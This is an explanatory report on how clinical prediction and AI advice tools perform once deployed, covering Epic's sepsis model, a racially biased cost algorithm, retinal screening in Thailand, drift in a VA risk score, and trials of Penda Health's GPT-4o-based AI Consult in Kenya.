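More than half of US hospitals and health systems use electronic health record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, within Epic's suggested threshold range of 5 to 8.

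| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33 per cent (843 of 2,552), and its positive predictive value was 12 per cent (843 of 6,971). Staff would therefore need to assess about 8 flagged patients to find one true case (1 divided by the positive predictive value). Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives the same number in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports 15 for what seems to be the same approach, but that does not fit a predictive value of 12 per cent. It also reports that staff who reassessed patients at every alert would need to assess 109 to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

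Doctors were already treating most of the patients whom the model correctly flagged. Only 183 of these 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the hospital would have had 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

Singh traces the poor results to how Epic defined sepsis when developing the model. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Rismani and colleagues warned of this danger in their analysis of the alert for premature babies.

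*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues in Michigan, measured how much the model depended on such clues. The study used 77,582 hospital stays and counted only predictions made before certain events. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

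| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 per cent of sepsis cases, signs of treatment, such as orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, appeared before the patient met the formal criteria. An evaluation that counts all predictions made before the criteria are met therefore still includes predictions that reflect what doctors have already done. Prediction is harder early in a stay because fewer test results are available, but alerts are most useful then.

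Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic disputed the first Michigan study, saying that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more cases than the 1,709 that the model missed at 6. The article also mentions an analysis of 11,500 patients that associated Epic's system with a 4 per cent reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. Deaths are a more important measure than alerts, but this association does not establish that the alerts saved anyone, because a hospital that installs a sepsis alert may also train its nurses and speed up its laboratory, and either could reduce deaths.

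The Epic sepsis model's accuracy also depended on the setting. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7 per cent within a six-hour window and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas.

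### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, a collection of decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures. The study followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems after each had switched to the new version. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

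| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients to assess per true case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

At the same sensitivity, the original version had a positive predictive value of 7 to 14 per cent, so the new one roughly halves the number of alerts clinicians must review for each true case. It performs nearly as well when the researchers count only predictions made before clinicians appear to suspect sepsis, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. The new version seems to have largely fixed the faults that Singh described.

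The remaining differences between hospitals are large. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would detect fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases, because it needs a threshold of 14 to detect that many. The model's scores are also unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model detects 60 per cent of the other 70 per cent, it detects about 42 per cent of the total. A faster laboratory could therefore increase the number of patients the model can assess.

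Wong and colleagues did not design the study to measure deaths, and it does not cover how nurses and doctors responded to each alert.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to warnings after receiving many of them, especially false ones. It can make a tool less effective even when its measured accuracy stays the same. If a model catches 60 per cent of sepsis cases, but nurses act on only half of its alerts and can't tell which are correct, the alerts will lead to action in only 30 per cent of cases.

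Some evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera while software marks possible growths on the screen. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) examined whether repeated prompts wear down doctors' attention. Sebin and Karaman Sebin summarise the result as declining responsiveness over a sequence of procedures.

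False prompts may also cancel the benefit of accurate detection. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* tested two products on about 3,000 patients in daily practice. Both detected every lesion and reacted in less than a second, but only the product with the lower rate of false prompts (0.6 per cent) significantly increased the detection of adenomas compared with colonoscopy without software. Because the study tested only two products, some other difference between them could explain the result. It does show that doctors will not necessarily find more adenomas with software that detects every lesion.

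Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing some of them. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that suppresses further sepsis alerts for eight hours after the first. The number of alerts fell substantially, but the share that were correct remained low. Under such a rule, a patient who sets off a false alarm at noon and deteriorates at four o'clock would produce no new alert. Hospitals can also have someone screen the alerts before they reach a doctor. Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that this may only transfer the work, so a hospital that counts only doctors' alerts could record an improvement while its nurses or pharmacists become overloaded.

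### Spending as a measure of illness

Many US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so health systems use commercial algorithms to identify candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms, using data from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 per cent of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider others who scored above the 55th percentile.

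The algorithm predicted the following year's care costs equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with a mid-range score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

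Accurate predictions of cost were unfair because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient cost about $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting transport or time off work, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination. If two people have equally severe diabetes but only one can get to the clinic for monthly specialist visits, the other will cost less, and a model that predicts spending correctly will give that person a lower score. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but this could not prevent the bias, which was in the quantity it predicted.

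Doctors did very little to correct the score's under-selection of Black patients. Among the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had chosen those with the most predicted illness at each level of the score. Human review was therefore a weak safeguard against a badly chosen target at this hospital, even though doctors had information from patients' records as well as the score.

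Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data to see how much the choice of target mattered. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of the group who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
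| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the model's target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group. The model became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so whether the original target was a mistake depends on the programme's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost is reasonable if the aim is partly to save money, but the hospital was using the score to find people with complex health needs.

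The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

In a separate simulation at the hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until those at the threshold were equally ill. Black patients' share of those the hospital would automatically identify for the programme rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. These results concern who gets a place and do not measure how much healthier the people left out would have been with one.

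### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can prevent blindness. Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, so nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics where Google was testing software to read the photographs.

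The software addressed delays and uncertainty in assessing diabetic eye disease. Nurses often sent apparently normal images in batches covering several weeks, and specialists typically took another one or two weeks to reply. Most nurses felt able to recognise the disease but did not know how to judge its severity. Some hoped the software would help them convince doctors who dismissed their assessments.

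Google's developers had trained the model on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones, a sensible safeguard because a model may miss disease in a dark or blurred photograph. In the clinics, nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics told the affected patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work.

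Suppose one patient in ten has disease that needs a specialist, and rejected images are no more likely than others to show it. If a clinic screens 100 patients and the software rejects the images of 20, 18 of those 20 will travel to a specialist unnecessarily. The other two need the appointment and could lose their sight if they don't go. None of these outcomes would count as a wrong diagnosis in a test of the software, because it made no diagnosis.

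The safeguard also created extra work for nurses, who sometimes had to retake or edit rejected photographs. They were frustrated when they could see no disease in an image but still had to refer the patient. Slow internet connections added to the delays because the software processed images on remote servers. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

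A clinic could spare some patients unnecessary travel without retraining the model. It could photograph patients in a darkened room, or send rejected images to the specialist who used to read every image, so that only patients with signs of disease had to travel. The second option would keep the safeguard but use some of the specialist time that the software was meant to save.

Interviews and observation are good for uncovering such problems, which a test of accuracy on stored images would probably have missed, but they are less good for measuring how common the problems are. Beede and colleagues worked alongside a separate study of the software's accuracy and aimed to understand the needs of patients and clinicians before wider deployment. They did not establish how many patients missed an appointment or lost sight because of these problems.

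A later and larger study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, included 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7 per cent accurate in detecting disease that threatened sight. Clinics referred 31.5 per cent of patients, including people with unreadable images or poor vision as well as those with signs of disease. A specialist also checked every image as a precaution, a protection that patients would not have in a service without those specialists.

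### A risk score that became less reliable

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score called Care Assessment Needs to identify patients who are likely to go into hospital or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined how well one version of the score, trained on 2016 data and introduced in January 2019, would have worked each year from 2016 to 2020. The study analysed 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million veterans, counting those in the top tenth as high-risk.

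| Year of score | Veterans who went into hospital or died within 90 days | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 48% | 18.3% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 47% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 50% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 48% | 14.3% |

Staff would have had to assess about 5.5 high-risk veterans to find one true case in 2016, and 7 in 2020. The false positive rate, the share of veterans without either outcome whom the score flagged, rose from 8.5 to 8.8 per cent, which meant an estimated 18,288 more false positives. The AUROC remained stable, so a hospital that monitored only that measure would have missed these changes.

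Most of the decline seems to have come from the setting. The health service ranks veterans by score and flags the top tenth, however many of them are likely to need hospital care. When fewer veterans go into hospital, the flagged group stays the same size and must contain more false positives. The relationship is:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × share with the outcome ÷ share flagged

With the unrounded 2016 sensitivity of 48.4 per cent and the 2020 outcome rate, the result is 0.484 × 2.97 ÷ 9.99, or 14.4 per cent, close to the actual figure of 14.3 per cent. The model was therefore about as good in 2020 as in 2016 at finding the veterans who went into hospital or died, but fewer veterans did. This also fits Kolla and colleagues' finding that the decline was no smaller when they retrained the model without the inputs that had changed most, such as the number of office visits.

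By the end, the model's predicted probabilities no longer matched what happened to the veterans at highest risk, which matters if staff use the probabilities themselves. Retraining might correct this, but it can't raise the positive predictive value much if the health service continues to flag 10 per cent of veterans when only 3 per cent will have the outcome.

Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift before the pandemic, which abruptly changed hospital care. People may have stayed away from hospitals in 2020 even when they were ill. If so, some of the "false positives" were veterans who needed treatment and did not get it. Hospital admission is an imperfect measure of need, as spending was in the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and the pandemic may have made it a worse one.

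The effect on care is harder to establish. Kolla and colleagues examined a quality measure that several of the health service's offices use, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. This share barely changed, from 2.9 per cent in 2018 to 2.8 per cent in 2020. But the proportion of those visited who neither went into hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61 to 69 per cent. Managers who looked only at the share visited could have missed this change in the kind of patient they were reaching. That is a problem for planning, though not necessarily for the veterans, since someone who lives longer than 90 days may still benefit from palliative care.

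The researchers recalculated the scores from past data, mostly from years before the health service introduced this version. This limitation is common. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that most studies of performance over time use research datasets, whereas a live system may receive its data later or in a different form.

### When treatment changes the data

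A predictive tool can look inaccurate when staff act successfully on its warnings. Suppose a model flags 100 patients on a ward as likely to need intensive care, and 40 of them would need it without extra treatment. The model misses another 10 patients who will need it. Staff treat the flagged patients early and keep 30 of the 40 out of intensive care.

| | If staff had not acted | In the hospital's records |
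|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who need intensive care | 40 | 10 |
| Unflagged patients who need intensive care | 10 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

In these invented figures, the model appears less accurate because its warnings led to early treatment that worked. An auditor who did not know about the early treatment might recommend switching the model off. Retraining it could be worse, because the new model would learn from the records that patients with these symptoms rarely need intensive care, and would give them lower scores. Staff would then stop treating these patients early, and more of them would deteriorate.

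Feedback from a model's alerts can also make the model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered a blood culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who does not have sepsis, and the alert could count as correct. Conversely, a patient with sepsis who never received treatment would not count as a case. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. However, all four sites had previously used alerts from the older version, so the earlier rate could have included the same distortion.

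Obermeyer and colleagues faced a related difficulty, because the algorithm's score helped decide who received extra care, and that care could have improved patients' health before the researchers measured it. They ran several checks and ruled out a large effect. For the veterans' score, palliative care visits are unlikely to explain the decline, since fewer than 3 per cent of high-risk veterans received them in each year examined. Other support could have kept some veterans out of hospital, but the study did not measure it.

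A hospital can avoid feedback by running a model silently, without showing staff its predictions, and then comparing those predictions with what happens to patients under ordinary care. This is easiest before launch, because hiding the predictions after staff depend on them would withdraw warnings that may be helping patients. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the sepsis model silently at the same time, but the four health systems were already relying on the alerts in patient care.

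## One advice tool in Kenyan clinics, studied in several ways

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to comment on clinicians' work. In early 2025, half of Penda's clinicians saw the comments, while the model ran unseen during the other half's consultations. That rollout is one of four studies of the tool, which together cover its advice, what clinicians did with it and how patients were doing two weeks later.

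Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. AI Consult sends their entries in the electronic record to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and returns the model's advice.

The tool has had two versions. In 2024, clinicians pressed a button and chose a type of reply, such as a long consultation or a short summary. In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that automatically checks the record whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge before going on.

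| Study | Version | Period | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and usage logs | Button | February to September 2024 | 42 staff and 258,106 visits |
| Record review | Button | July to September 2024 | 1,469 visits |
| Quality-improvement study | Automatic alerts | January to April 2025 | About 39,600 visits |
| Randomised trial | Automatic alerts | April to July 2025 | 9,691 patients |

### Why clinicians used the button or left it alone

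Use of the button rose from 4 to 47 per cent of visits in eight months, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. Some staff feared at first that the tool would replace them, and they credited training and help from colleagues for their growing confidence. Slow internet connections discouraged use. Nine interviewees thought the tool could lengthen consultations, while 13 said it saved them from walking to another room to ask a colleague.

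Clinicians also did not press the button when a case looked familiar. This is a serious weakness in a safety tool, because a clinician who mistakes a heart attack for heartburn sees a familiar case and has no reason to ask for help. Penda made the second version automatic partly so that clinicians would not have to decide when to use it.

Clinicians approved of 99.5 per cent of the replies they rated. They acted on the advice much less often. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators found no change attributable to the model in 62 per cent of the visits they reviewed.

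### Harmful advice and harm avoided

The evaluators in that review were Kenyan doctors, who read each clinician's first notes, the model's reply and the final notes. They covered only visits where the clinician had requested the long consultation. Long consultations made up 15 per cent of requests in the usage logs, against 61 per cent for short summaries, and some clinicians said they kept them for complex cases. The results may therefore not apply to the advice that clinicians read most often.

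Evaluators found a safety concern in 547 (37 per cent) of the clinicians' 1,469 first drafts, most often an inappropriate medicine, and rated the possible harm as severe or life-threatening in 137. Of the model's replies, 115 were potentially harmful, and 67 of those affected the final notes.

The paper's abstract reports that the model's advice "fully mitigated" an existing risk in 118 visits. The detailed results show that this is a mistake. Advice fully mitigated the risk in 67 visits and partially mitigated it in 51, and the table of results combines the two. Of the 547 records with a safety concern, 12 per cent therefore ended with the risk fully mitigated and 22 per cent with at least some improvement. (The 67 full mitigations and the 67 harmful recommendations in the final notes are different sets of visits.)

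The review contrasts that 22 per cent with the 58 per cent of harmful recommendations that reached the final notes, and concludes that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice. The comparison is not entirely fair. A later audit of the cases that evaluators had flagged as major found that most were omissions, for example when the model endorsed a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. If the clinician ignored the model and left that treatment in the notes, it could count as harmful advice adopted, but reducing a risk required the clinician to change something. Some of the gap may therefore reflect clinicians' tendency to leave their notes as they were.

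Fifty replies contained invented or inaccurate statements, and some of these errors arose from the local setting. One clinician wrote "FGC", meaning "fair general condition", and the model read it as "female genital circumcision". Another reply treated a blood oxygen level of 95 per cent as abnormal. Healthy people tend to have slightly lower readings in Nairobi because the air is thinner at about 1,800 metres above sea level. A test on records from a coastal hospital with different abbreviations would not have exposed either problem. Penda could address both by adding a list of abbreviations and a local oxygen range to the model's instructions.

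Such mistakes can also make clinicians trust the tool less, as false alarms do. For example, interviewees said the model classified Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, as an antibiotic.

Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the visits with harmful advice and found no resulting injuries. This check would not have identified a patient who got worse and went to another clinic.

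### Fewer errors with automatic alerts

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the rollout of the automatic version. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the alerts. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. For the main results, a panel of 108 doctors, who did not know about the tool, graded the notes from a smaller sample of 5,666 visits. The table covers the graded visits from March and April 2025.

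| Type of error | Visits with an error, no alerts | Visits with an error, alerts | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5) | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3) | 13.9 |

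The error rates in the second and third columns are calculated from the published figures in the last two.

In February, the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4.3 per cent, and the confidence interval included no effect. The software recorded red alerts even for clinicians who could not see them, and clinicians who could see them left them unresolved almost as often. Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40 per cent among those who could not. Penda also adjusted the model's instructions during the first month, but it used GPT-4o throughout, so much of the later improvement probably came from how the clinics used the tool.

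The doctors graded notes and did not see patients, so better notes, rather than better care, could explain the improvement. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with alerts and 490 without. A clinician might ask every mother whether her child has been vomiting but write down the answer only when the software prompts it. This explanation is hardest to rule out for history-taking, which improved most. The doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

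OpenAI funded this study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the doctors who graded the notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and the tool runs on an OpenAI model. Because the doctors did not know which visits had involved the tool, OpenAI's interest is unlikely to have influenced individual grades, but it could have affected the choice of what to measure and emphasise. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models grade the notes, and their grades showed larger reductions in treatment errors than the doctors' grades did, of 19 and 22 per cent. They acknowledge that this may be because clinicians had been revising their notes to satisfy one language model before another graded them.

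The study also shows that the tool missed many errors. When its last signal on treatment was green, doctors still found a treatment error in 34 per cent of visits, compared with 68 per cent when it was red. For investigations, the error rate was about the same whatever the colour, at 29 per cent after red, 33 per cent after yellow and 31 per cent after green. A clinician prone to automation bias could easily take a green signal to mean that there was no error.

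Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with alerts and 13.0 minutes without them. Over a shift of 20 patients, that difference adds up to more than an hour of extra work. In the later trial, however, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the rollout, two of them about deaths. One patient who died was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The software had correctly produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but it failed to display red alerts reliably at that early stage, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software had flagged a need to examine the heart and lungs more closely, but the clinician was in the group that was not shown alerts.

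Korom and colleagues judge both deaths potentially preventable. Such cases look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, since the tool's first check was red for some part of the record in almost half of all visits. But the alerts in these two cases concerned the right organs, which supports their judgment. The investigators found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm, though in three reports it had failed to suggest a safer course.

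### The randomised trial

Four days after the rollout ended, another study of the automatic version began, this time with patients' health as the main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports this cluster-randomised trial. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and each patient belonged to their clinician's group. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Agweyu and colleagues state that OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance to develop the tool but had no role in the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

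Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. A patient counted as a treatment failure if they returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of Kenyan family doctors judged each case. The researchers lost contact with about 1 per cent of patients, whereas about 60 per cent had not answered Penda's follow-up calls during the rollout.

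Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). Before adjustment, the odds of failure were about 8 per cent higher with the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, they were 23 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a difference in either direction.

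Raw and adjusted figures can show opposite effects when the groups draw patients in different proportions from each clinic. The trial assigned clinicians to the groups, so most of a clinic's patients could end up in one group. The Kawangware clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
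|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined figures because most of its patients come from the clinic where failure is more common. Adjustment avoids this by comparing patients within the same clinic. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal in their own data, but the uneven mix of clinics is a likely cause. Their estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. However, these are not 14 independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

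The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that had triggered red alerts. It judged 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 clearly so, or 4.2 per cent in total. The figure for the button was 7.8 per cent, but the two reviews used different questions and different kinds of output, so these rates cannot establish that the automatic version is safer.

Clinicians followed the advice fully after 195 of these alerts, partly after 573 and not at all after 232. The panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. It had rated 918 of the outputs mostly or definitely safe, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions were responses to sound advice, which clinicians had presumably ignored or followed only in part. Clinicians at Penda therefore neglected good advice far more often than the model gave bad advice.

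### What the trial can rule out

No serious adverse event in the trial was, in the panel's judgement, related to the tool. A count of zero does not mean a risk of zero, and the "rule of three" gives a quick estimate of how large the risk could still be. If each patient has a probability *p* of suffering an event, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which is the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval:

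3 ÷ 4,693 = about 1 in 1,560

Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so the trial's results are compatible with anything from no related serious events to about 256 a year. The true upper limit is probably somewhat higher, because patients of the same clinician are not independent. The rule also assumes that the panel would recognise a related event. That is difficult when the tool fails to flag a problem, because the patient then looks like anyone else whose clinician missed a diagnosis. The abstract says that the assistance "was safe", but the discussion warns against reading the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

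In an early safety audit in 2024, Penda's quality team found no unsafe reply among the 99 it could rate from the button version. By the same rule, the true rate could still have been 3 per cent because the sample was so small. The larger record review later found major safety concerns in 2.5 per cent.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 per cent. They attribute its imprecision partly to an unexpectedly low rate of failure, but the control group's rate was the 2 per cent they had assumed. The greater problem is that few advice tools could be expected to halve treatment failure. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from *p₁* to *p₂*, a standard approximation for the number of patients needed in each group is:

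7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

By this calculation, a trial would need about 21,600 patients in total to detect a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, which is close to what the trial estimated. Applying the trial's own adjustment for patients who share a clinician raises the number to about 32,000, more than three times as many as took part.

Detecting a difference in rarer outcomes takes far more patients. Only 14 people in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital, a rate of between 0.3 and 0.4 per cent. To detect a fall from 0.4 to 0.3 per cent, the formula gives a sample of about 110,000 patients, before allowing for the fact that some patients share a clinician. Simulations by two independent academics also put the number needed to detect modest differences in such events above 100,000. The trial's organisers decided not to extend it because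 of the cost and practical difficulty.

### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

As in the rollout, the tool improved the notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Patients fared about the same, which may seem odd if clinicians reasoned better.

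The error rates from the rollout suggest an explanation. Doctors found a treatment error in 57 per cent of visits without alerts, yet treatment failed for only 2 per cent of the trial's control group, so most of these errors cannot have caused a failure within two weeks. The alerts prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one error in 50 caused such a failure, that would mean 1.4 fewer failures per 1,000, a fall from 20 to 18.6. A trial would need more than 300,000 patients to detect that difference.

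Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people who visit a primary care clinic would recover anyway. A child with a cold gets better whether or not the clinician prescribes a needless antibiotic. Other benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. Treating high blood pressure may prevent a stroke years later, but the trial would not record that benefit.

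NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case that a short follow-up could have missed. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who diagnosed a heart defect. If she had sent him home and he had seemed well two weeks later, a study might have counted his treatment as a success. We can't tell from one case how often the tool helps.

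In an unplanned analysis, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9 per cent of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients who expected an antibiotic and did not get one may have gone elsewhere for it. A tool that reduced needless prescribing could therefore make a clinic look worse on this patient-reported measure.

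Another possibility is that the tool improved notes more than care. In the trial, 76 per cent of feverish patients in the AI group received antibiotics, compared with 79 per cent in the control group, and the groups did not differ clearly in new diagnoses of high blood pressure. These comparisons concern the care clinicians gave, a step between the notes and patients' outcomes, and they give little sign of a large change. But there were only 315 feverish patients, too few to rule out a useful change.

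The trial's circumstances may also have hidden some benefit. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas coaching and rankings had accompanied the improvement during the rollout. Penda's care was already good by local standards, which left less to improve. Clinicians in the two groups also worked side by side and could share what they learned. During the rollout, the share of visits where the first check was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians with alerts, so they seem to have learned from the tool. Any who then joined the trial's control group could have kept those habits.

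### One prescription, four methods

In one case from the rollout's safety reports, a patient received a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, and AI Consult did not suggest an alternative. Penda learned of the case because somebody reported it. The four kinds of study would each have treated it differently.

The doctors who graded notes in the rollout would probably have marked the prescription as a treatment error. They could compare the two groups to show whether such errors became rarer with alerts, but they did not see the tool's output, so they could not have known that it had missed the danger. The evaluators in the record review read the model's advice alongside the notes and could have identified the omission. But they had no comparison group, and they would not have seen the visit unless the clinician had pressed the button.

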